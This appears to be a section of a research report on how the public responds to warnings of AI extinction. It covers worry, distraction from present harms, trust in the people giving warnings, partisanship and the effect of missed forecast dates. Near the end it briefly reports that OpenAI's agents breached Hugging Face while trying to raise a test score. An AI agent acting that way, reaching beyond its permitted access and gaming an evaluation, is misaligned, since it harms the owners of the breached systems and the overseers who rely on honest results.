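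Greater worry might also add little to support for regulation, because support is already high among people who aren't worried. In *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), the consultancy Engagious tested six measures, including federal tests of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. Respondents supported them whether or not they worried about catastrophic future risks. But AIMS found a strong link between perceived risk and support for slowing or banning AI, so the effect of worry may depend on the policy. Most voters lose nothing when a company has to report accidents, but they give up a better model if the company is stopped from building one.

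A similar experiment on the warnings of 2026 would need to describe an AI catastrophe instead of job losses, and ask participants about a slowdown as well as their worry. To test Witte's account, half the participants in each group could also read about a safety measure that might work in time. Researchers would need about 1,570 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between those given a near date and those given a distant one.

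## Whether warnings of extinction crowd out concern about present harms

Some critics argue that extinction warnings draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, false information and lost jobs. In experiments, people who read about extinction mostly stayed just as concerned about those harms. It is harder to tell whether years of warnings have changed what newspapers cover or how officials spend their time. By contrast, some campaigners who take extinction seriously complain that it gets so little public attention that they would do better to talk about jobs and children.

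### The distraction argument

Newspapers have limited space, parliamentary committees have limited time, and foundations have limited money. Human extinction makes a better story than a biased hiring tool, and famous scientists and company heads are willing to talk about it. If it takes attention and money that would have gone to the hiring tool, the people whom the tool wrongly rejects are less likely to get help, even though the harm to them is real and extinction is speculative. AI companies may also benefit, because a debate about future superintelligence puts less pressure on the products they sell now.

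Warnings of extinction could draw legislators' effort away from bias even if nobody worried less about it. A legislator who cares equally about bias and extinction may still have time for only one bill.

Nature's editors made the argument in a June 2023 editorial, a month after the Statement on AI Risk. They wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", according to *Big bang, low bar*, which replies to them. In Scientific American the same year, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued for basing AI policy on relevant research, and complained that too much of the field's work comes from company laboratories or academics with industry funding. The concern is older than the 2023 letters. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* quotes an arts and humanities scholar who thought books by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom had made superintelligence very easy to talk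 about, but that this didn't mean it was the greatest risk.

The weak point of the crowding-out argument is its assumption that warnings of extinction draw attention away from other harms of AI. They could instead draw it away from unrelated subjects, such as tax policy or football. A reader who becomes alarmed about one danger of a technology may also become more alert to its other dangers.

### The finite pool of worry

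The psychological version of the argument is the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, which the psychologist Elke Weber applied to environmental concern in the 1990s. It holds that people have a limited capacity for worry, so worrying more about one threat makes them worry less about others. The hypothesis seemed to be supported by research after the 2008 recession, which found that concern about climate change fell as people's money troubles grew.

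The COVID-19 pandemic was a much harder test. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. On three of four questions about how serious climate change is, the average answer did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", it fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Respondents became very slightly more convinced that climate change is real and that people cause it. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55 percent chose climate change and 33 percent COVID-19.

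People did talk less about climate change on social media during the pandemic. The share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145 percent in the year before the pandemic to 0.064 percent between March and August 2020. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) found that sharing of links about climate change on Facebook in the United States dropped by 80 percent in the spring of 2020. Sharing recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires.

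Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, measured both worry and attention in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. An earlier poster on the project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), reports that people whose worry about COVID-19 rose also tended to worry more about climate change. The researchers concluded that attention may be finite but that there is little evidence that worry is.

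Beiser-McGrath (2022) also used British panel data but concluded that COVID-19 led to a decline in climate and environmental concern. The review *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* calls the evidence for the hypothesis mixed. Evensen and colleagues' result doesn't rule out that the pandemic lowered concern about climate change, because the 14 months between their surveys also included school strikes, Extinction Rebellion protests and the Australian wildfires, which could have raised it.

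If the same pattern holds for AI, talk of extinction could push bias out of the news without making anyone care less about it. But extinction and biased decisions are both dangers of AI, whereas COVID-19 and climate change are separate problems. The pandemic's link to the economy may be a closer comparison. In the 2020 poster, more attention to COVID-19 went with more attention to unemployment, which people could see the pandemic was causing.

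### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction argument directly in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first experiment had 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June. All participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and nobody took part twice.

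The researchers assigned participants to four groups. Three groups read five headlines with short introductions, the first about AI as a threat to humanity, the second about its present harms and the third about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone.

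Everyone then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits in up to three ways: whether AI is capable of causing them, how likely they are within ten years, and how significant the impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed these ratings. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses across the three studies, so they adjusted the p-values upwards to allow for chance findings.

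| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
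| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven effects of extinction headlines on concern about present harms are positive, the opposite of what we would expect if the headlines distracted people. Only one of the six is statistically significant after adjustment. The negative effect is from Study 2, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower. That result just missed statistical significance, and Study 3 did not replicate it.

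The Study 2 result deserves some weight. Judging by the unadjusted p-values, each of the two estimates of impact has a standard error of about 0.15 points. The simple average of the two estimates is −0.16, give or take about 0.2, so the headlines could have lowered the perceived impact of present harms by as much as a third of a point, which is small on a ten-point scale, or not at all. Hoes and Gilardi say roughly that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is fair, but the title of their article is more definite.

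Whichever headlines they had read, participants in the experiments also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and thought present harms more likely. Journalists often confuse this with the finding about distraction, but it doesn't show whether warnings of extinction distract people from present harms. People could be more concerned about bias than extinction and still be losing interest in bias. The result is also unsurprising, because AI already makes some biased decisions and will almost certainly make more in the next ten years.

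The University of Zurich press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* says that people are "much more worried" about present risks. Participants rated capability, likelihood and impact, so their worry is inferred. They rated the impact of existential and present risks about the same, which is odd if they took the existential risk literally. Perhaps many ratings were near the top of the scale, or participants found it hard to imagine anything worse than mass unemployment.

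### What one set of headlines cannot show

Hoes and Gilardi asked every participant about present harms, which makes distraction harder to detect because a question about bias reminds people of a harm they might otherwise have overlooked. An open question such as "What, if anything, worries you about AI?" would be a better test because it would show whether people think of bias on their own.

The comparison with people who read nothing also leaves out critics' fear that editors run a story about extinction instead of one about a faulty welfare algorithm. Readers then miss what they would have learned from the other story, so the relevant comparison is between people who read about extinction and people who read about present harms. Months of coverage could also have effects that five headlines don't. Readers might gradually come to think "AI risk" means robots and extinction, or get bored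 with the whole subject.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) used longer texts in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms affects readers' views, and found that it made little difference. They also had 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and answer questions before and after. These readers ended up with a worse view of AI's overall effect on society and less confidence that testing can make AI safe, but their views on whether AI will replace human work hardly changed.

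Hou and colleagues report these results as Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data on safety testing were about 37 times more probable if views had changed than if they hadn't, while the data on work were 7 times more probable if views hadn't changed. The results were inconclusive for the fear that humans will lose control of AI, although this is the danger such articles seem most likely to bring to mind.

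Reading about catastrophe seems to have made people more negative about AI in general, without reducing the threat they saw to human work. This is only a rough test of whether such warnings distract from present harms. The questions about work were mostly about whether AI will match or replace doctors and teachers, and people can expect that without being concerned about it. All 97 people read the catastrophe articles, so there was no comparison group to show how much answers change when people are asked twice. The questions on safety testing also differed before and after, which could account for some of that shift.

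### News, searches and grants after 2023

Warnings of extinction do not seem to have crowded present harms out of the news, which mentions extinction relatively rarely. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined English-language news from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the 16,312 articles that described a negative impact of AI, 7.24 percent mentioned existential risks (extinction and loss of control). Risks to society, such as lost jobs and political deception, appeared in 50.6 percent, and legal and rights-related risks in 32.9 percent. Discrimination and bias alone appeared in 13 percent. Right-leaning outlets covered existential risks somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1 against 6.8 percent).

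These percentages are approximate. Allaham and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the impacts into categories and kept only the six categories in which it found at least 70 percent of the cases that human coders identified. They also couldn't retrieve about three quarters of the articles they wanted because of paywalls and dead links, so newspapers that charge readers are probably underrepresented.

An average over nearly three years can't show whether stories about bias declined when stories about extinction increased. Even a fall in the share of stories about present harms wouldn't show that there were fewer of them. If a newspaper ran 100 stories on present harms and none on extinction one year, then 300 and 30 the next, the share on present harms would fall from 100 to 91 percent while their number tripled.

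*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that the number of articles on AI in Swedish newspapers rose sharply from January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. Articles about short-term risks increased most, and those about long-term risks more modestly. This suggests that articles about long-term risks were not replacing those about short-term risks, although short-term coverage might have grown even faster without the competition.

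*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) suggests that present harms can also get lost when coverage is vague about AI's dangers. After ChatGPT's release, language about danger rose from 1.76 to 2.19 percent of the patterns of meaning that the researchers counted in coverage of AI. References to "AI risks" or "AI dangers" with no explanation of what they were also became more common, and readers of such articles wouldn't learn about either biased algorithms or extinction.

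Other measures don't show much displacement either. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" were higher after the extinction warnings of spring 2023 than in the months between ChatGPT's release and those warnings, though searches for lethal autonomous weapons fell. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation granted the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year as its 2021 grant of $0.57 million over five years. But at the UK's AI Safety Summit that November, three of the four discussions of risk dealt with subjects related to extinction, the kind of focus critics had feared.

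Interest in AI as a whole was growing very fast in 2023, which complicates all these measures. That growth could have raised searches and grants for every AI topic, including some that would have received even more without the extinction warnings. Grants also take months to arrange, so a shift in foundations' priorities might not have been visible by the end of the year. The evidence counts against a large and immediate displacement of concern about present harms, but a small or slow one could still have happened.

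### The case for talking about jobs and children instead

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that three years of prominent extinction warnings failed to produce a lasting public movement, and that focusing on concrete harms would work better. This complaint from campaigners is hard to reconcile with the critics' complaint that the warnings distract people from present harms. If the public has mostly ignored the warnings, they are unlikely to have distracted it much. Both groups could be right if the warnings have absorbed the attention of officials and journalists but not of ordinary citizens.

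Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI. One co-author works at Blue State, a campaign agency, and another at the Centre for Future Generations, a policy think tank. They consider catastrophic risks real and want governments to reduce them, so they have no obvious motive to understate the risk of extinction. But organisations that design campaigns have an interest in showing that the choice of message matters.

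Their explanation is partly psychological. They think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and pay little attention to dangers they can't relate to their own lives. They acknowledge that they are inferring this from research on other subjects and have no experiments showing it with AI.

Their main evidence is a message test from 20 and 21 October 2025. A sample of 1,063 Americans saw 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, people saw four messages and picked the ones that would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each message therefore appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 ÷ 18).

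Of the six themes, jobs scored highest, children also scored well, and existential risk came last. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but people aged 18 to 24 were less negative about it and placed it fourth.

This method is good at ranking messages but can't measure how well any of them works. In its simplest form, a message gains a point whenever someone picks it as best and loses one whenever someone picks it as worst, so the scores always add up to zero. Some messages will rank low even if all 18 would persuade people to protest, and some will rank high even if none would. A theme's score also depends heavily on how the researchers worded its three messages. The mental health theme scored badly largely because of one message about an AI therapist, and without it would have been about average. Poor wording could also have lowered the extinction theme's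 score.

No one actually signed or wrote anything, either. Trippenbach and colleagues report from their focus groups that people care deeply about jobs but rarely connect the risk to politics, and often think it is up to them to retrain. This is a serious problem for job loss, the theme that won. Similarly, in Menon and Zhang's experiment, texts about job losses raised concern a little without changing what people wanted from government.

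Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Statement on AI Risk came out, but remained far below the level that searches for "AI suicide" reached after news reports of people who killed themselves following long conversations with chatbots. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when they rose along with coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. Searches for "AI extinction" may understate concern, however, because someone frightened by the 2023 statement might have typed "will AI kill us" or just read the news.

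Trippenbach and colleagues hope anger about concrete harms will also lead to protection against catastrophe, because safety tests, independent audits and liability rules could address both. They admit this isn't guaranteed. A campaign about chatbots and teenagers might end with age limits, which would do nothing about superintelligence.

### Extinction warnings in autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation posts in September 2026 showed that a warning of extinction can get attention. This is consistent with the prediction by Trippenbach and colleagues that bold warnings would get attention but then fail to move people. Their ranking of themes also held up fairly well, since extinction still ranked well below job losses in the October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, after more than a month of such warnings.

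The same poll is some evidence against the distraction argument. Most respondents saw a high risk of job losses and greater inequality, when extinction had rarely been so prominent in the news. But without answers to the same questions from before September, nobody can rule out that concern about both risks was even higher before then.

The autumn was also not a clean test of abstract warnings against concrete ones, because Coxon and Amodei could point to the Hugging Face breach. It gave people a real example to recall, which Trippenbach and colleagues had thought extinction warnings lacked. Repeating their test with the same 18 messages would show whether the breach made extinction warnings more persuasive. Adding a message about the breach would show whether people now count loss of control among the concrete harms.

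## Whom people believe, and what missed dates do to trust

Many of the people who warn about AI run the companies that build it, and most Americans don't trust them. In September 2026, 74 percent of adults in the Quinnipiac University Poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 percent who had none. Yet 73 percent were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, as some of those leaders say it could. At least 47 percent must have both distrusted the leaders and shared this concern, because even if all of the 26 percent who did not express distrust were concerned, they would account for only part of the 73 percent.

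Many Britons also dislike AI companies but agree with a warning from one of their leaders. TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* reports that 59 percent of Britons have an unfavourable opinion of AI companies, compared with 52 percent for arms manufacturers. But in King's College London research described in ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*, nearly six in ten agreed with Amodei, who predicted in 2025 that within five years AI could do away with half of the white-collar jobs open to beginners.

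### Sharing a fear with people one distrusts

Perhaps people believe the leaders but disapprove of them. Someone might believe Amodei about the danger but distrust him for building the technology anyway. In Politico's September poll, about half of Americans said that AI leaders who warn of human extinction genuinely believe it, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing to make AI products seem more powerful or important, Anadolu Agency reports. If half the public thinks the leaders are sincere and 74 percent distrusts them, at least 24 percent must do both (50 + 74 − 100), though this figure is approximate because it combines two polls with different samples.

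People could also have been worried about AI already, whether or not they believed executives. In an August 2023 YouGov survey, 86 percent of respondents believed that AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023).

Or distrust may add to the worry, since a dangerous technology seems more dangerous when careless people control it. In 2000 the psychologists Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich found that people who trusted the authorities managing a hazard tended to see less risk in it, mainly when they knew little about the hazard. Americans seem to doubt that AI researchers are careful. The study behind the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* traced much of the negative view to a belief that AI science has unintended consequences. People who simply dislike AI might also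 report both distrust and worry.

If people worry because they believe the leaders, those who trust the leaders should worry most, but if distrust feeds the worry, or dislike of AI causes both distrust and worry, those who distrust them should worry most. The overall percentages fit either pattern, so a pollster would have to compare the two groups within one sample. The closest evidence is from the 2023 AIMS survey, in which Bullock and colleagues found that people with less trust in AI companies were more in favour of slowing AI down. Support for caution therefore doesn't seem to depend on trusting the companies, but it is unclear whether distrust or a general dislike of AI explains it.

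### Sincere warning or sales pitch

Listeners judge a claim partly by what the speaker gains from it. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, students read an argument about the powers of the courts from either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts, but he was very persuasive when he argued for stronger ones, because he had nothing to gain from them.

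An oil executive who says that oil is harming the climate is speaking against his own interest. An AI executive's interest is harder to judge, because saying that AI could end humanity also implies that AI is extraordinarily powerful. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, thinks AI company heads make bleak statements partly to raise funds and partly to justify their existence, according to Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026). Investors who hear that only a few companies can safely build something so powerful may want to own part of one. Suspicion grew in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger of Anthropic endorsed his former colleague Jacob Coxon's warning. He did so weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and many people called his post either a blunder or calculated "fear marketing", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*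 (2026).

Critics also suspect the companies of wanting rules that would hurt their competitors. A compulsory safety test that costs $10 million would be a nuisance for OpenAI but could ruin a start-up. PJ Media's opinion column *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering* (2026) accuses Elon Musk of having this motive when he calls for a slowdown. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described a similar case, in which Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons and bootleggers supported them because they sold more whiskey when the shops were shut. The bootleggers' profits didn't show that the Baptists were insincere or that the law was bad.

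The warnings seem to work badly as advertising to consumers. Almost one in four Britons told the pollster Opinium in September 2026 that they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of the warnings, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. Most of these people said they had only cut back, and their accounts of their own habits may not be accurate. Several company heads also told Axios privately that they feared a movement to ban AI. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, called the backlash "extremely hurtful" and blamed it on "doomers", Futurism's *AI CEOs Baffled by Hatred of Their Technology* reports. This weakens the explanation that the warnings are marketing, though a message can put off customers and still attract investors.

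Some of the leaders also held these views before they had a product to sell. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Many people with no AI company to promote share the concern. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad and permanent, though only about one in seven of those invited replied.

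Whether regulation would burden smaller AI companies more than large ones depends on the rules. California's SB 1047, a 2024 AI safety bill, would mainly have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so most start-ups would have been exempt. A company that wanted regulation mainly to burden smaller rivals had little reason to support the bill. OpenAI's opposition to it could fit that motive, but it also suggests that the company's enthusiasm for regulation had limits. Altman had told the US Senate a year earlier that the government should license the most powerful models.

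### What costly acts prove

A sacrifice is better evidence of sincerity than a statement alone if an insincere person would be unlikely to make the same sacrifice. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares away, but he didn't know that when he refused, so his refusal is still good evidence of what he believed.

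Coxon gave up a job at one of the world's most valuable AI companies shortly before its planned share sale. He insisted that what he posted was not a marketing trick, but some commentators were unconvinced, according to Interia, a Polish news site. That theory fits him poorly, since he accused his former employer of acting irresponsibly. He may have had other motives. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria*, an opinion piece, lists his many media appearances and describes his message as a pitch for government regulation. But someone who believes that AI might kill everyone would also go on television and ask for regulation, so his appearances don't show whether he is sincere.

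Companies' sacrifices are harder to interpret. In 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, because it feared criminals would misuse the model. Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping* reports that Altman called this "fear-based marketing", and that OpenAI soon released its own security tool, also with restricted access. Restricting a release loses some sales, but it also produces headlines about how powerful the model is, so a cynical company might do it too. Cancelling a profitable product while a competitor sold something similar would be stronger evidence of sincerity.

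All of this is only about sincerity. Kokotajlo could have been willing to lose a fortune and still be wrong about AI. The public may understand the difference between being sincere and being right better than journalists do, since half of Americans called the warnings sincere in the same month that only 17 percent thought AI almost certain to destroy humanity.

### Changing the messenger

To find out how much the messenger matters, researchers would need to attribute the same warning to different people. No published experiment seems to have done this for human extinction from AI, with an executive, a former employee, a scientist and a politician as the messengers. Dan Kahan's work on nanotechnology suggests that people listen to experts whose values seem close to their own, but the experts in it were fictional.

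Research on climate change offers closer evidence. In an experiment published in 2018, the political scientists Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs corrected false claims about the climate and attributed the correction to Republicans, Democrats or scientists. The correction worked best when it was attributed to Republicans, especially among Republican readers. A Republican who affirms climate science is saying something unexpected, like the criminal who wanted stronger courts.

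By that logic, a former employee could be the most persuasive source on AI. Executives know what is happening inside their companies but have shares to sell, while university scientists have less to gain but may not have seen the newest models. Someone who has just resigned has inside knowledge and has given up the salary that would have raised suspicion. This may be partly why Coxon's post spread so far. However, Axios reports that his warning became much more explosive only when Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, backed him.

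Polls give a rough ranking of whom people trust. In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, about half of Americans had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop AI, and about half had the same confidence in the US military. Confidence in technology companies was slightly lower. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026), Americans wanted policy debates on AI to focus slightly more on science (57 percent) than on the public's values (42 percent). Neither result shows how much a scientist's warning would change anyone's mind. People can also trust a group to build something without trusting its forecasts.

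### Trump, Sanders and Bannon

Most people follow politics only loosely, and they can form an opinion on an unfamiliar subject by adopting that of a politician they like. The political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope tested this in 2017, using the fact that Donald Trump had supported both liberal and conservative positions on many issues. Support among Republicans shifted toward whichever position, liberal or conservative, they were told Trump held.

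On 14 September 2026, Trump called fears about AI a "hoax" by the radical left and compared them to what he called the global warming scam. Interia reports that he also cited competition with China as a reason to keep going. Much of the movement that elected him was hearing the opposite from Steve Bannon, his former chief strategist. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) describes Bannon's appearance that week at the same Washington forum as the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. Both men think AI is dangerous, but they disagree about what to do about China. Sanders wanted Trump to agree with China's president, Xi Jinping, on a pause and a ban on superintelligence, while Bannon wanted to start by cutting off China's supply of American chips and removing Chinese scientists from American laboratories.

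The political scientist John Zaller argued in 1992 that well-informed voters in both parties move together when the parties' leaders agree and apart when they disagree. His theory is hard to apply to AI because Republican leaders disagree with one another. AI could become a partisan issue like climate change if most of them take Trump's side, but Bannon gives conservatives a way to worry about AI without agreeing with Democrats.

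Trump voters and Harris voters gave fairly similar answers in Politico's poll, but the poll can't show whether Trump's remark had an effect. Public First conducted the poll from 13 to 15 September, so some respondents answered before he made the remark and others had barely had time to hear of it. The share who saw at least a significant risk of AI destroying humanity was 9 points higher among Harris voters than among Trump voters. A month later, the poll for ABC News and the Washington Post found a 16-point gap between Democrats and Republicans in the share who saw a high risk of extinction.

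That is what we would expect if Republicans had followed Trump, but the evidence is weak. If each group had about 800 people, the standard error of the 7-point increase would be a little over 3 points, so chance could just barely explain the increase. The questions also differed, and not all Trump voters are Republicans. The AP-NORC poll of late September is more convincing. It found a far wider gap on whether AI is developing too fast than YouGov had found in May, though this comparison is also between different pollsters.

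Trump may also have influenced Democrats. Much of the divide opened because liberals became more worried after 2023 while conservatives stayed about the same. In experiments published in 2012, Stephen Nicholson, another political scientist, found that people moved away from a policy when the other party's leader supported it, and that this effect was stronger than the effect of their own leader's support. Liberals who watched AI executives befriend the Trump administration had a new reason to dislike the industry. The divide took three years to open, so a remark made in September 2026 can hardly account for it.

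Opinion has started to divide by party, but far less than it has on climate change. CBS News found in mid-September that views on AI did not closely follow partisanship. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that few Americans give either party an advantage in handling AI, and that 67 percent disapprove of how Trump handles it. Even so, most respondents in the September Reuters poll wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

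### False alarms

A warning that gives a date carries a risk that vaguer warnings avoid. If the date passes and nothing has happened, people may conclude that the source was wrong and ignore the next warning.

Weather forecasters have studied false alarms for decades. About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado appears in the area during the warning. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in places with different false-alarm rates. After allowing for other differences between the tornadoes and the places, they found that a tornado killed between 12 and 29 percent more people where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. This suggests that false alarms make people less likely to take shelter, but Simmons and Sutter did not observe people's decisions.

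Survey results are less consistent. In a regional survey by Joseph Ripberger and colleagues, people who thought their local warnings were inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less and were less inclined to act on a hypothetical warning. JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States in 2019 and found no link between a county's actual false-alarm rate and whether residents said they would protect themselves. Most residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Many people apparently don't notice false alarms, and only those who do seem to become less trusting or less willing to act.

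Missed dates for AI could damage trust more than false tornado warnings do. People in Oklahoma see tornadoes every year, so they know that some warnings are right, but no one has seen a superintelligence. Sheltering from a tornado takes an hour in the basement, whereas halting AI development could cost companies billions of dollars and delay new medicines. Listeners may also treat everyone who warns about AI as a single source. If Coxon's date passes quietly, people may trust Geoffrey Hinton less too, even though he never endorsed that date.

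### Deadlines for action

Campaigners use "deadline" to mean either when something might happen or how long people have left to prevent it. Coxon's fear that AI could be out of control by the end of 2027 is the first kind, and Hinton's view that Congress has "maybe a year" is the second. When a deadline of the second kind passes, the public can respond in two harmful ways. Some people will decide that it was a false alarm, and others that it is too late to do anything.

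In 2019, Shinichiro Asayama and colleagues wrote that they feared a fixed deadline for climate action would damage the credibility of climate science when it passed, and that a sense of emergency could help to justify drastic measures. The year before, the UN's climate panel had published a report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming, and politicians and activists turned it into a claim that the world had 12 years left to save the planet. The report said that warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate, and that emissions would need to fall by about 45 percent by 2030 to keep warming below that level with little or no overshoot. It did not imply that 2030 separated a safe climate from a lost one, since every additional fraction of a degree does more harm. Asayama and colleagues wanted the panel to challenge the deadline publicly.

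This case against deadlines rests on argument rather than data, and there is also a case for them, because deadlines get people to act. A government that promises to cut emissions "eventually" is easy to ignore, and few people would have marched over a range of dates from 2030 to 2052. AI may also have a sharper point of no return than the climate does. If companies build a system that nobody can control, rules that arrive a month later are useless, so there would be a real deadline even though nobody knows the date.

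### When prevention looks like a false alarm

A date can also pass quietly because people took the warning seriously. Many twentieth-century computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so engineers feared that on 1 January 2000 computers in banks, power stations and hospitals would treat the new year as 1900. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide finding and fixing the fault. Very little went wrong on the day, and many people decided that the warning had been a hoax or a way for consultants to make money.

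The Y2K danger was real in at least some systems. A laboratory computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated women's ages after the date changed to 2000, and more than 150 pregnant women were wrongly told they had a low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. But the economist John Quiggin, a sceptic of the spending, pointed out that countries and small businesses that had done little to prepare came through about as well as those that had spent heavily. Defenders of the spending reply that those countries relied less on computers and received corrected software from suppliers elsewhere. Both sides may be partly right, since fixing the most important systems could have been well worth the money even if much of the other spending was wasted.

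The same dispute would follow an AI slowdown. If companies slowed down in 2027 and there had been no catastrophe by 2031, campaigners would say that the slowdown had worked, sceptics would say that it was never needed, and both claims would fit the facts. Year 2000 engineers could partly answer the sceptics, because they could set a computer's clock forward and record the program failing. The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents provides similar evidence about the risk of cyberattacks. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, because the agents were trying to get a better score on a test, not to take over the world.

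### Forecasts that moved

Prominent AI forecasters have been wrong in both directions. In 2016 Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do the job better within five years. Five years later, hospitals still needed them. In 2023 he said he had once thought AI smarter than humans was 30 to 50 years away or further, and that he no longer believed this. People who remember only the radiology prediction will think Hinton exaggerates, but he believes his earlier estimate for smarter-than-human AI was too long.

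Groups of experts have changed their forecasts too. Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 a year later. That change got much less public attention than Kokotajlo's revision in the other direction. His median was 2028 when he published *AI 2027*, and in November 2025 he wrote that his forecast was now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, suggested that *AI 2027* should be renamed if its author now expected 2030.

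Krishnan had a point about the title, but a forecaster's date can slip without any mistake on their part. Suppose a forecaster thinks transformative AI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in any given year if it hasn't arrived already. The chance that it arrives within n years is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which reaches 50 percent after about six and a half years. At the start of 2027, her median is therefore the middle of 2033. If it hasn't arrived by the start of 2030, her median is the middle of 2036. Her yearly estimate is still 10 percent, but the public sees her date move back three years and may well think she is making excuses.

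Evidence can still count against her forecast. On her assumptions, there is only a 12 percent chance (0.9²⁰) of 20 years passing without transformative AI, so if it hasn't arrived by 2047, her listeners should seriously doubt the forecast.

How much a missed date should count against a forecaster depends on the probability they gave. Suppose a listener starts out thinking that the forecaster and a sceptic who gives the event no chance are equally likely to be right. The table shows how confident she should be in the forecaster if 2030 passes without the event.

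| Forecaster's stated chance by 2030 | Listener's confidence in the forecaster afterwards |
|---|---|
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 95% | 5% |

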